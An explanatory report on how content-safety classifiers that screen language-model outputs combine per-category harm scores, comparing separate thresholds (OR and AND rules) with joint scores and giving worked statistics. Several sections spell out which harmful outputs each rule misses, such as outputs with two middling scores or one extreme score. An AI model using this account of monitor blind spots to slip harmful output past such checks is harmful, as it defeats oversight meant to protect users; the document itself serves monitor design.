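# Separate Thresholds or a Joint Score: How Content-Safety Classifiers Decide What to Flag

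## How does a content-safety classifier turn scores into a decision?

A content-safety classifier is a program that takes a piece of text or an image and returns one or more numbers estimating how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that build applications on language models use these classifiers to check both what users type and what the model writes back. The main concern here is the second use. After the classifier scores an output, the application either flags or passes it, then uses that decision to show it, withhold it or send it to a human reviewer.

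When a classifier returns one score, the developer picks a threshold and the system flags every output whose score reaches it. Many classifiers, though, return a separate score for each kind of harm, such as hate, violence and self-harm. The system can then compare each score independently with its own threshold, or combine the scores into one number and compare that with a single threshold. The two approaches miss different harmful outputs and flag different harmless ones.

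### From text to flag

OpenAI's moderation model is a good example because developers can use it for free and OpenAI has published a fair amount about it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2, 2026) lists thirteen categories. Six are broad: harassment, hate, illicit (advice on how to commit illicit acts), self-harm, sexual and violence. The other seven are narrower: harassment/threatening, hate/threatening, illicit/violent, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions, sexual/minors and violence/graphic. The model returns a score and a yes/no flag for each category, plus one overall flag for the whole item.

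OpenAI lets developers request moderation in the same call that generates a chatbot's text, and returns one set of results for the user's input and one for the output. It has said little about how its current moderation model computes scores, beyond stating in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it built the model on GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of that year. The predecessor is better documented. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe replacing the last layer of a small transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) with eight separate "heads", one per category. Each head turned the network's internal representation of the text into a single number. They found less interference with separate heads than with one shared output layer.

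The classifier then compares the scores with the thresholds. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, shows a full result for a single frame of a war film. The violence score is 0.860, and its flag is "true". The violence/graphic score is 0.377, and its flag is "false". The other eleven scores are all below 0.003. OpenAI's technical reference for the service, *Moderations*, defines the overall flag as whether any category is flagged, so the overall flag here is also "true".

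OpenAI does not publish the thresholds in these documents. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted the scores of an image that the model had flagged for violence at only 0.35. For the war film, the model did not flag violence/graphic at 0.377. This suggests that the two categories have different thresholds, since a shared threshold low enough to flag the image would also have flagged the film (unless OpenAI changed the model in between). Another user guessed that OpenAI tunes the thresholds by hand. That is speculation, though it fits the two examples.

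The developer decides what the application does with a flag. In its current guide, OpenAI suggests using the overall flag for a first-pass decision and the category flags and scores for logging, routing and human review. It asks developers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". One reason is that a refusal can itself trigger a flag, because a model that explains why it won't describe how to build a weapon is still writing about weapons. Blocking is also limited when an application streams text to the user as the model writes it, because the scores arrive only after the output is complete.

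Developers can ignore OpenAI's flags and set their own thresholds on the scores. OpenAI warns that such custom rules may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. This has already caused trouble. A developer posting as adharbertwork, in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, reported raising the thresholds and still getting far too many flags, and another user replied that the new model had rescaled everything, so that any threshold from the old one had to be set afresh. (OpenAI presented the 2024 scores as calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.8 should correspond to roughly an 80% chance of a violation.)

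### Counting the mistakes

Any flagging rule misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. Most of the usual measures of its performance come from one table, which counts how many harmful and harmless outputs the rule flagged and how many it didn't. In an invented example, a rule checks 100,000 outputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It catches 69% of the harmful outputs and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

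| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,068 | 98,932 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful outputs that the rule flags, 69 of 100. The *miss rate* is the rest, 31%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that the rule flags, 999 of 99,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 69 of 1,068, or about 6%. So a rule whose recall and false-alarm rate look respectable produces more than fourteen wrong flags for every correct one.

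The cause is rarity. If *p* is the share of outputs that are harmful, then

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate).

Recall and the false-alarm rate each describe one class of outputs, so they do not change when harmful outputs become rarer, but precision falls. On a test set that is half harmful, the same rule would have a precision of almost 99%. Test sets often contain more harmful examples than benign ones. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares moderation systems, includes one dataset with 1,100 harmful requests and 300 benign ones. That mix is sensible for measuring detection, but it cannot show how precise a system would be in real traffic.

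Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. In a separate experiment on random samples of production traffic, 3.4% received at least one undesired label. With the recall and false-alarm rate from the table, precision would be about 71% if 3.4% of items were harmful and below 3% if 0.04% were. These figures come from the early years of OpenAI's service, and the first two describe what users typed, so they are not estimates of the rate of harmful outputs today. Still, given these figures, 1 in 1,000 seems reasonable for an example.

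The 69% recall is, if anything, high. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1% on a test covering finance, medicine and law. At that rate, Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, caught 35.5% of harmful prompts and 48.1% of harmful responses. With 48.1% recall, the precision in the example would fall below 5%.

Precision matters most where people have to review every flag. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes a different OpenAI classifier, which detects images of child sexual abuse. In OpenAI's own early evaluation, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Recall therefore stayed nearly the same while precision roughly doubled.

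All of these measures depend on the threshold. To evaluate a score without choosing one threshold, researchers calculate the measures across the full range of thresholds. Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate gives a curve, and the area under it is the *AUC*. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the *AUPRC*. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful outputs in the test set, so the AUPRC, unlike the AUC, tends to be lower when harmful outputs are rarer.

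A classifier can rank content well and still make poor decisions if its threshold is in the wrong place. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares OpenAI's moderation scores with human labels on 1,500 AI-generated images. For self-harm, the AUC was 0.95, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only 14.9% of the self-harm images. For violence, the AUC was 0.94, and the same threshold caught 68.6%. The self-harm scores put the images in nearly the right order, but 0.5 was much too high a threshold for them. The AUPRC differed more between the two categories, at 0.66 for self-harm and 0.91 for violence. This is probably at least partly because self-harm was rarer, as annotators found it in about 6% of the images and violence in about a third. The Test used images, so the numbers may not carry over to text.

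*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), an evaluation of recent moderation models, reports both AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). AUPRC measures how well a model ranks content, while F1 measures its performance at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

OpenAI reports AUPRC figures for its moderation model on text, and they vary a good deal by category. The June 2026 document lists 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.841 for self-harm, 0.790 for hate, 0.673 for self-harm/instructions and, lowest of all, 0.637 for harassment/threatening. Every narrower category scores below its broad parent. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects weaker scores and how much reflects rarer categories, because OpenAI does not list how many test examples each category had. OpenAI ran these evaluations for the model's release on September 26, 2024,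 on the public datasets available then. Still, the spread is wide enough that a developer should not assume all thirteen scores are equally reliable.

### Three ways to combine scores

Two scores of the same output, *s*₁ and *s*₂, can have separate thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The *OR rule* flags the output if *s*₁ ≥ *t*₁ or *s*₂ ≥ *t*₂. The *AND rule* flags it only if both conditions hold. A *joint score* combines the scores into a single number, such as a weighted sum *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂, and the system flags the output if that number reaches one threshold *t*. The weights can come from a developer's judgment or from training on labelled examples.

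The war-film frame shows how the rules can lead to different decisions. Its two relevant scores are 0.860 for violence and 0.377 for violence/graphic. With a common threshold of 0.5, the OR rule flags the frame and the AND rule passes it. The plain average of the two scores is about 0.62, so an average rule would flag the frame at a threshold of 0.5 and pass it at 0.7.

OpenAI's overall flag is an OR rule over thirteen categories. When all the thresholds are equal, an OR rule is equivalent to thresholding the highest score, and some software works this way. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation* describes a wrapper around OpenAI's service that reports the highest category score as its overall score. Giakoumoglou and colleagues did the same where a moderation system had no category matching the harm they were testing. Although the highest score is a single number, this method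 belongs with separate thresholds because one high score is enough to reach the threshold, and several middling scores are never combined.

Developers often add further conditions. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* stops an output if OpenAI's overall flag is "true" or if the violence score is above 0.5. This is another OR rule, but the second condition may be redundant. If the model already flags violence at 0.35, as the forum post suggests, any output scoring above 0.5 has already been flagged. People usually propose the AND rule to reduce false alarms. In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, another forum thread, a user says that someone running two moderation engines could block content only when both flag it, or whenever either does. The user considers the second option safer.

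The scores are related, partly by definition, which makes it harder to work out how each rule affects the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Harassment/threatening is harassment that also involves violence or serious harm, so every text in the narrower category also belongs in the broader one. Hate/threatening is likewise a subset of hate, and violence/graphic of violence. The scores don't seem to be constrained to follow this nesting. In the war-film result, harassment/threatening scores 0.0022 and harassment only 0.0012, though the discrepancy matters little because both scores are close to zero and neither category applies to images. A text that really is a threat would probably score high in both categories, so the second high score adds less information than it appears to.

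Categories can also overlap without being nested. For example, a threat against a religious group can be both hateful and violent. Among samples that Markov and colleagues selected because they were likely to be harmful or hard to classify, about 40 in 100 had at least one undesired label, and those 40 had about 54 labels in total, some of which came from nested categories. In the image study, prompts meant to elicit self-harm content produced violent content in 71.9% of cases and self-harm content in 34.5%. The scores may also be correlated because of how the classifier works. All eight heads in OpenAI's earlier model used the same internal representation of the text, so an odd phrase that caused an error in one head could easily cause an error in another.

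Some classifiers give one overall score, so the developer has no category scores to combine. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is safe, and many guard models answer with a single word. *TWGuard* (2026) turns that word into a score using the probability *p* with which the model produces it. The score is *p* if the word is "unsafe" and 1 − *p* if it is "safe". The network combines any evidence of hate, violence or other harm into that one number, which is in effect a joint score and needs only one threshold.

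The choice between separate thresholds and a joint score therefore arises only when an output has several scores. These may come from one model with many categories, like OpenAI's, or from several detectors running side by side. Waibl and colleagues compared 33 moderation systems from 17 developers, so there are many detectors to combine. A company that runs two guard models on every output gets two "unsafe" probabilities and again has to decide what to do when one is high and the other is low.

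## What do separate thresholds miss, and what do they wrongly flag?

When each category has its own threshold, each can raise its own false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of OpenAI's thirteen categories wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. The overall flag is an OR rule, meaning that it is raised if any category is flagged, so it could be wrong on anywhere from 1% to 13% of harmless outputs. A developer can't work out where in that range it falls from the thirteen separate rates alone.

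### How false alarms add up

The upper limit is the sum of the thirteen rates. An output with two false flags counts twice in that sum, so the sum is too high if any harmless output sets off more than one category, and exact otherwise. The lower limit is the highest rate for any single category, because the overall flag is "true" whenever any category's flag is. The overall rate stays at 1% only if the same harmless outputs set off all thirteen categories.

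If the alarms are independent, a harmless output gets past one category with probability 0.99 and past all thirteen with probability 0.99¹³, or about 0.878. The overall false-alarm rate is then about 12.2%. For *n* categories that each have a false-alarm rate of *a*,

*a* ≤ overall rate ≤ *n* × *a*, and overall rate = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ if the alarms are independent.

Other fields use the same arithmetic. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the product formula for a series of medical tests, and *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (Nascimento, Batista and colleagues, 2026) proves the two limits for factory sensors that each have their own alarm.

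In the earlier table of 100,000 outputs, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 12.2% would increase wrong flags from 999 to about 12,200, while there would be at most 100 correct flags.

A real classifier's overall false-alarm rate probably falls somewhere in between. If OpenAI's seven narrower categories raised false alarms only when their parent categories did, and the six broad categories were independent of each other, the overall rate would be about 5.9%. That figure is one guess among many, because how often alarms coincide depends on both the classifier and the traffic. An application for writing crime fiction, for example, will produce many harmless texts that look both violent and threatening.

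So the developer has to measure the overall rate by running the complete rule on a sample of harmless outputs and counting those that get at least one flag. Adding up the false alarms in each category gives the 13% figure again, which counts an output more than once if several categories flag it.

A developer who wants to keep the overall false-alarm rate within 1% without measuring how the categories' alarms overlap can divide 1% by thirteen and allow each category about 0.077%. This works however the alarms overlap, and it is barely stricter than assuming independence, which allows each category 0.0773% instead of 0.0769%. But if the alarms mostly coincide, the overall rate will be well below 1% and the thresholds will be higher than necessary. The classifier then misses harmful outputs that lower thresholds would have caught within the 1% limit.

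### Two scores at the same false-alarm rate

A small example with two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, shows how much each rule catches. On harmless outputs, each score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On harmful outputs, the distribution is the same except that the mean is 2. The two scores are uncorrelated within each class, so once we know whether an output is harmful, *s*₁ doesn't help predict *s*₂. Every rule is set to an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

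Real category scores run from 0 to 1 and do not follow bell curves. The scale makes no difference to separate thresholds, because stretching or squeezing a score moves its threshold too, so the rule flags the same outputs. The assumptions that matter are that the two scores are equally good, that harmful outputs score higher on both, and that the scores are uncorrelated within each class.

*Q*(*t*) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies above *t*. A threshold of *t* on one score flags a fraction *Q*(*t*) of harmless outputs and *Q*(*t* − 2) of harmful ones.

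With one score alone, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. Recall is *Q*(0.33), or about 37%.

Under the OR rule, a harmless output passes only if both scores stay below their thresholds. With equal thresholds, (1 − *Q*(*t*))² must be 0.99, so each score may wrongly flag about 0.5% of harmless outputs, which raises the threshold to 2.57. Each score then misses 71.7% of harmful outputs. Both scores miss about 51% of them (0.717²), so recall is about 49%.

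The AND rule flags an output only when both scores reach their thresholds, so *Q*(*t*)² must be 0.01. Each score can then reach its threshold on 10% of harmless outputs, which lowers the threshold to 1.28. Each score reaches that threshold on 76.4% of harmful outputs, and both do on 0.764², or about 58%.

The second score therefore helps under either rule, and in this example the AND rule catches more. Adding the two scores and applying a single threshold would catch more than either rule, about 69%.

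With more categories, the OR rule needs higher thresholds to keep the same overall rate. For thirteen independent scores and an overall rate of 1%, each threshold would have to rise to about 3.17. If a harm raises only its own category's score, again by 2, that score would catch 37% of such outputs if used alone, but about 12% as one of thirteen.

### The shape of what each rule flags

A graph with *s*₁ on the horizontal axis and *s*₂ on the vertical axis shows why the two rules differ. Harmless outputs form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), and harmful ones form a cloud of the same size centred on (2, 2). Each threshold is a straight line parallel to one of the axes, so separate thresholds can only divide the graph into rectangles, some of them unbounded.

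The OR rule flags an output if either score is at least 2.57. It passes an output at (2.4, 2.4) but flags one at (2.6, 0), even though the second score is average for a harmless output. The AND rule flags an output only if both scores are at least 1.28. It flags (2.4, 2.4), as one would want, but passes (4, 1) because the second score is slightly too low, even though the first is extremely high.

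Together the two pairs of thresholds divide all outputs into four groups.

| Scores | Share of harmless outputs | Share of harmful outputs | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at least 2.57, the other below 1.28 | 0.90% | 13.4% | Flags | Passes |
| Both at least 1.28 but below 2.57 | 0.90% | 23.1% | Passes | Flags |
| Both at least 1.28, and one or both at least 2.57 | 0.10% | 35.2% | Flags | Flags |
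| All other combinations | 98.10% | 28.3% | Passes | Passes |

The rules disagree only about the groups in the top two rows. Each group contains 0.90% of the harmless outputs, so flagging either one adds the same number of false alarms. But outputs with two middling scores make up 23.1% of the harmful class, while those with one very high score and one low score make up 13.4%. This difference accounts for all of the AND rule's lead.

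The OR rule misses outputs that score moderately high in two categories. A half-joking threat against a religious group, for example, might score fairly high for both hate and violence. Most of the OR rule's false alarms are harmless outputs with one abnormally high score. The AND rule misses outputs that score extremely high in only one category.

This last weakness makes the AND rule a poor fit for harm categories. Suppose a harm raises *s*₁ by 2 and leaves *s*₂ unchanged, as self-harm instructions might if *s*₁ scores self-harm and *s*₂ scores hate. With the same thresholds as before, the OR rule catches about 29% of these outputs and the AND rule about 8%. The AND rule is better suited to two detectors of the same harm, because a harmful output should raise both scores. It would make no sense across all thirteen of OpenAI's categories, because almost no harmful text is hateful, sexual,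 violent and encouraging of self-harm at once.

### Believing the positive or the negative

Doctors face the same choice when a patient has had two tests. In medicine, the OR rule is called "believe the positive" and the AND rule "believe the negative". Both names are keywords of *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989), and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* still uses them.

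The medical literature usually describes the two rules as a trade-off. Believing the positive catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and believing the negative does the reverse. According to the abstract of *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*, combining yes-or-no results always involves some such trade-off. In a study of chlamydia tests, *Combination of Individual Tests to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Chlamydia trachomatis Detection*, requiring two or more positive tests gave a false-alarm rate between 0% and 7.3%, depending on the combination of tests, but recall of only 11.1% to 55.6%.

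The AND rule has the higher recall in the example because its thresholds can be lowered, whereas a medical test often comes with a fixed cutoff. If both scores kept the threshold of 2.33 that suits one score alone, the AND rule would catch only about 14% of harmful outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The OR rule would catch 61%, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The AND rule reaches 58% only when its thresholds drop to 1.28, which raises its false-alarm rate to the allowed level.

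Developers who combine ready-made flags are in the same position as the doctors. The forum user who described blocking content only when two moderation engines agree was doing this. That rule will reduce false alarms, but it will probably miss more harmful content unless the developer also lowers the engines' thresholds.

The AND rule's recall is at least the sum of the two tests' recalls minus one, however the tests are related. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* takes this lower limit from a textbook by Pepe. In the example, each score has a recall of 76.4% at the AND rule's threshold, so the combined recall must be at least 52.8% and can't exceed 76.4%. The 58% figure depends on the scores being uncorrelated among harmful outputs.

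### A parallel from factory control

Engineers who monitor production lines have worked on this problem since the 1940s. Their traditional tool is the control chart, which plots one measurement over time and signals when it moves too far from its usual value, typically by three standard deviations. At that limit, a stable process sets off a false alarm about once in 370 observations (0.27%). A factory that measures several things can keep one chart for each, which amounts to an OR rule. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* warns that false alarms then accumulate, by the same formula as above. Thirteen independent charts would produce a false alarm about once in 29 observations.

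According to the chapter, the obvious remedy is to widen the limits on every chart, but this makes the charts slower to show a real change, and separate charts can already be slow to do so when the measurements are related.

Harold Hotelling proposed an alternative in 1947, in work on bombsights. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) treats that work as the start of the field. Hotelling's statistic, T², combines all the measurements into a single distance from the usual average. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, explains that this distance accounts for how the measurements vary together. When the measurements are independent, T² is proportional to the sum of their squared standardized values. A T² chart has one upper limit, and with two measurements the region it accepts is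 an ellipse instead of the rectangle that separate thresholds produce.

An observation can lie inside the rectangle and outside the ellipse. The textbook chapter gives an example with 20 groups of four observations, each with two measurements that normally rise and fall together (their correlation is about 0.92). The separate charts for the two measurements flag none of the groups, but the T² chart flags groups 10 and 20, where each average is unremarkable alone but the pair is unusual given the correlation. The T² limit was not especially strict, since the software set its false-alarm rate at 0.54%, the combined rate for two independent charts.

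Nascimento and colleagues give a more extreme case, a theoretical process with two measurements whose correlation is 0.9. The correlation then flips, so that one measurement goes up exactly as far as the other goes down. Each measurement keeps the same average and spread, and separate charts take about 370 observations on average to signal the change, while the joint chart takes about two. The comparison slightly favours the joint chart, because its false-alarm rate is 1%, against at most 0.54% for the separate charts. Even with the overall rates matched, the separate charts would take at least 100 observations.

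A joint region can also remove alarms. In the same paper's water-quality data, one sample was outside the limits for acidity, but the joint chart didn't flag it because its phosphate level was about what one would expect at that acidity. Both kinds of chart flagged three other samples, and the joint chart flagged no additional ones. It is unclear whether the removed alarm was false, because nobody had independently established which samples were bad.

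*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) makes the general claim that such charts detect more and prevent false alarms because they account for the relationships between measurements. I would be careful about applying that claim to content safety.

A factory engineer wants to know about any unusual combination of readings, including unusually low ones, but a moderator doesn't need to see an output just because its hate score is exceptionally low. In the two-score example, a T² rule would flag outputs whose squared scores add up to at least 9.21. Only a quarter of its false alarms would have two above-average scores, and its recall would be about 49%, the same as the OR rule's. Replacing the rectangle with a curve therefore doesn't improve recall here, because the T² rule also flags outputs on the low-scoring sides of the curve,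 where harmful ones are unlikely.

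## What is the best rule for several scores at once?

Each region of scores that a rule flags adds to both its recall and its false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is capped at 1%, the best rule first flags the regions where harmful outputs are most concentrated relative to harmless ones, then adds regions in that order until it reaches the cap. The T² rule wastes part of the 1% by flagging low-scoring outputs.

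The OR and AND rules already differ in this way. Outputs with two middling scores, which only the AND rule flags, are about 26 times as common in the harmful class as in the harmless one. For outputs with one very high score and one low score, which only the OR rule flags, the ratio is about 15. Shrinking the groups to single points gives the *likelihood ratio*,

*L*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = *p*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂) / *p*₀(*s*₁, *s*₂),

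where *p*₁ is the probability density of that pair of scores among harmful outputs and *p*₀ is its density among harmless ones. A pair with *L* = 10 is ten times as probable among harmful outputs as among harmless ones.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule needs only this ratio. They were writing about when to reject a hypothesis, but their argument also applies here if the hypothesis is "this output is harmless" and a flag rejects it. Among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags every output with *L* ≥ *k* has the highest recall, where *k* is the value that produces that false-alarm rate.

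The proof is short. Take any other rule with the same false-alarm rate and ignore the outputs that both rules flag, since they count equally for both. Call the outputs that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags *A*, and those that only the other rule flags *B*. Write *P*₀ for a set's share of harmless outputs and *P*₁ for its share of harmful ones. The false-alarm rates are equal, so *P*₀(*A*) = *P*₀(*B*). Everywhere in *A*, *p*₁ is at least *k* times *p*₀, and everywhere in *B* it is less than that. Therefore

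*P*₁(*A*) ≥ *k* × *P*₀(*A*) = *k* × *P*₀(*B*) ≥ *P*₁(*B*).

The other rule flags outputs with a lower ratio in place of some with a high ratio, at the same false-alarm rate, so its recall can't be higher.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma leaves open how many false alarms to accept. Neyman and Pearson compared that choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, and they left the balance between false alarms and misses to the investigator.

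### Ranking by the probability of harm

A developer would usually find it more natural to ask how likely an output is to be harmful, given all its scores. Medical statisticians call this probability the *risk score*. If *p* is the share of all outputs that are harmful, Bayes' rule gives

risk = *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

For a fixed *p*, the risk rises whenever *L* rises, so the two rank outputs in the same order and a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, used the Neyman-Pearson lemma to show that the risk score gives the highest possible recall at every false-alarm rate. Decision theorists had already justified the risk score because it minimises the expected loss from errors, but McIntosh and Pepe's result does not require assigning a loss to a missed case or a false alarm.

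If harmful outputs become more common, every output's risk goes up but the outputs' order stays the same. To keep the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on risk would have to rise, while a threshold on *L* could stay where it was.

### When harm raises both scores

In the running example, harm raises the average of both scores from 0 to 2. The density of a bell curve with mean *m* and a standard deviation of 1 is proportional to exp(−(*s* − *m*)²/2), so the likelihood ratio for one score is

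exp(−(*s* − 2)²/2) / exp(−*s*²/2) = exp(2*s* − 2).

Since the scores are unrelated within each class, their ratios multiply, and *L* = exp(2*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ − 4). *L* depends only on *s*₁ + *s*₂ and rises with it, so the best rule adds the two scores and applies one threshold to the sum.

Among harmless outputs, the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at 3.29. Among harmful outputs, the sum has a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation, so the threshold is half a standard deviation below that mean. Recall is *Q*(−0.50), or 69%, compared with 49% for the OR rule and 58% for the AND rule.

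On the graph, the boundary is now a diagonal line. The OR rule passed an output at (2.4, 2.4), whose likelihood ratio is about 270, and flagged one at (2.6, 0), whose ratio is only 3.3. The AND rule passed an output at (4, 1), whose ratio is about 403. The sum rule classifies all three correctly because it flags only outputs with a ratio above 13.2.

These are also the recall and false-alarm rate in the report's first table, where 1 in 1,000 outputs was harmful and most flags were wrong. No rule that uses only these two scores could have higher recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An output at the threshold has a 1.3% chance of being harmful, and even one with scores of (4, 1) has only about a 29% chance. Fewer wrong flags would require better scores or a stricter threshold.

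The sum is still the best rule if harm raises both scores by 1 or by 3 instead of 2, because *L* still depends only on the sum. If harm raises *s*₁ by *a* and *s*₂ by *b*, the best joint score is *a* × *s*₁ + *b* × *s*₂. In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) state more generally that adding is the most powerful method for any number of independent bell-curve measurements that all shift by the same amount.

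### When harm raises only one score

The sum does much worse when harm raises only *s*₁, as in the earlier case of self-harm instructions. Its mean among harmful outputs is then 2 instead of 4, while the second score adds as much noise as before. With the same threshold, the sum's recall falls to *Q*(0.91), or 18%, while the OR rule catches 29% of harmful outputs.

If the developer knew that harm always raised the first score, the best rule would ignore the second and catch 37%. Neyman and Pearson illustrated the general point with a drawing of three clusters of points, one for the hypothesis under test and two for possible alternatives. The best region for detecting one alternative was wrong for the other.

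A moderation system faces both alternatives at once, since one harmful output may be hateful and the next may encourage self-harm. If harm raises one score or the other with equal chance, the density among harmful outputs is the average of the two possibilities, and

*L* = ½ exp(2*s*₁ − 2) + ½ exp(2*s*₂ − 2),

which is proportional to exp(2*s*₁) + exp(2*s*₂). Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *AID*, also treat unsafe content as a mixture of sources when they apply the lemma to safety detectors.

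Exponentials grow so quickly that the larger score usually accounts for nearly all of this total. At (3, 1), for example, the two terms are about 403 and 7. Thresholding the total is therefore almost the same as thresholding the highest score, which is what the OR rule does with equal thresholds. The two rules differ mainly when both scores are high but close to the OR rule's threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that threshold is 2.57 and the threshold for the total is about 178. The total at (2.4, 2.4) is 243, so only the rule based on the total flags it.

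That corner matters little when harm raises only one score. The best rule's recall is then also about 29%, well under one percentage point above the OR rule's. It can't be lower, because the alternatives here are mirror images of each other, and *On likelihood ratio tests* shows that in such cases averaging their likelihood ratios is at least as powerful as taking the larger one.

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are more critical of the OR rule. They work with *p-values*, where a score's p-value is the share of harmless outputs that score at least as high. Flagging an output when its smallest p-value falls below a threshold amounts to the OR rule. In their analysis, this method is exactly optimal only if the other scores are somehow forced to be less extreme than the top one, and they call it "very difficult to justify in practice". In this example, though, the OR rule is so close to the best rule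 that a developer would struggle to measure the difference.

Fisher's method is a compromise that adds the logarithms of the same p-values. One very small p-value counts for a lot, but two fairly small ones can also trigger a flag together. In the example, the method flags an output when the product of the two p-values is below about 0.0013. The table compares the rules, all at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

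| Rule | Recall if harm raises both scores | Recall if harm raises only one |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 69% | 18% |
| Fisher's method | 66% | 26% |
| AND rule | 58% | 8% |
| Sum of exponentials | 53% | 29% |
| OR rule | 49% | 29% |

Fisher's method comes within about three points of the best rule in both columns. It also needs no harmful examples, since the p-values depend only on how harmless outputs score. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses it for that reason to combine detectors of inputs unlike a model's training data. Nobody knows in advance what those inputs will look like, so the likelihood ratio can't be computed.

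Whether the sum or the OR rule is better depends on how often harm raises both scores. The sum catches more overall if both scores rise in more than about 34% of harmful outputs. In the labelled sample from OpenAI's earlier moderation work, at most about 35% of the harmful texts had more than one label. That upper limit is close to the break-even point, but the comparison is rough because the sample was not random and a text can raise a score without being given the label.

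### More than two categories

With more categories, a sum includes more irrelevant noise. If there are thirteen independent scores and a harm raises only one of them by 2, the sum of all thirteen catches about 4% of such outputs at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the OR rule catches about 13%. If the harm raises three scores, the sum catches 25% and the OR rule 33%. If it raises four, the sum catches more than the OR rule, 46% against 41%.

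Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) studied this crossover in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, where the problem is to detect whether any of *n* possible effects in a regression is real. A test that pools all the evidence is essentially optimal when about √*n* or more of the effects are real, and separate comparisons are optimal when no more than about the fourth root of *n* are. For thirteen scores, these values are about 3.6 and 1.9. They may match the figures above partly by luck, since the theorems describe what happens as *n* grows without limit.

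That leaves the range between the fourth root and the square root of *n*, where earlier work had found the highest score to be an inferior test. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, trace that finding to the assumption that every real effect has the same size. When sizes vary at least as widely as they would under a bell curve, the largest effect tends to stand out, and thresholding the highest score does as well as any method, in the limit, whenever fewer than about √*n* effects are real. Harmful texts surely vary in severity too, so this result seems more relevant to moderation than the equal-sized version. In simulations, they found that a hybrid of the highest score and a sum of squares had high power however many effects were real, much as Fisher's method does with two scores.

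### Estimating a joint score from data

In practice, developers don't know the densities *p*₁ and *p*₀, so they collect outputs that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run the classifiers on them and fit a joint score to the results.

*Linear discriminant analysis*, which Ronald Fisher introduced, is the oldest of the common methods. It estimates each score's average in the two classes and how the scores vary and move together, then calculates a weighted sum. In the running example it would give both scores a weight of 2, which ranks outputs exactly as the plain sum does. It assumes that the scores follow bell curves in each class, with the same spreads and correlations in both. Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, showed that Fisher's weights still give the best weighted sum at every false-alarm rate when one class is more spread out, provided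 that every score's spread is larger by the same factor and the correlations are the same. Some curved boundary does better still in that case. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (Meisner, Carone and colleagues, 2017) explains that the weighted sum beats every nonlinear rule only when both the spreads and the correlations are equal across the classes.

*Logistic regression* estimates the risk score directly. It assumes that

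log(risk / (1 − risk)) = *c* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂

and chooses the constant and the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The scores don't have to follow bell curves, but the logarithm of the likelihood ratio must be a weighted sum of them. This suits moderation in one respect. Harmful outputs are rare, so a developer will often collect extra ones for training. If the model is right, over-sampling them changes the constant *c* but not the weights, and the ranking survives.

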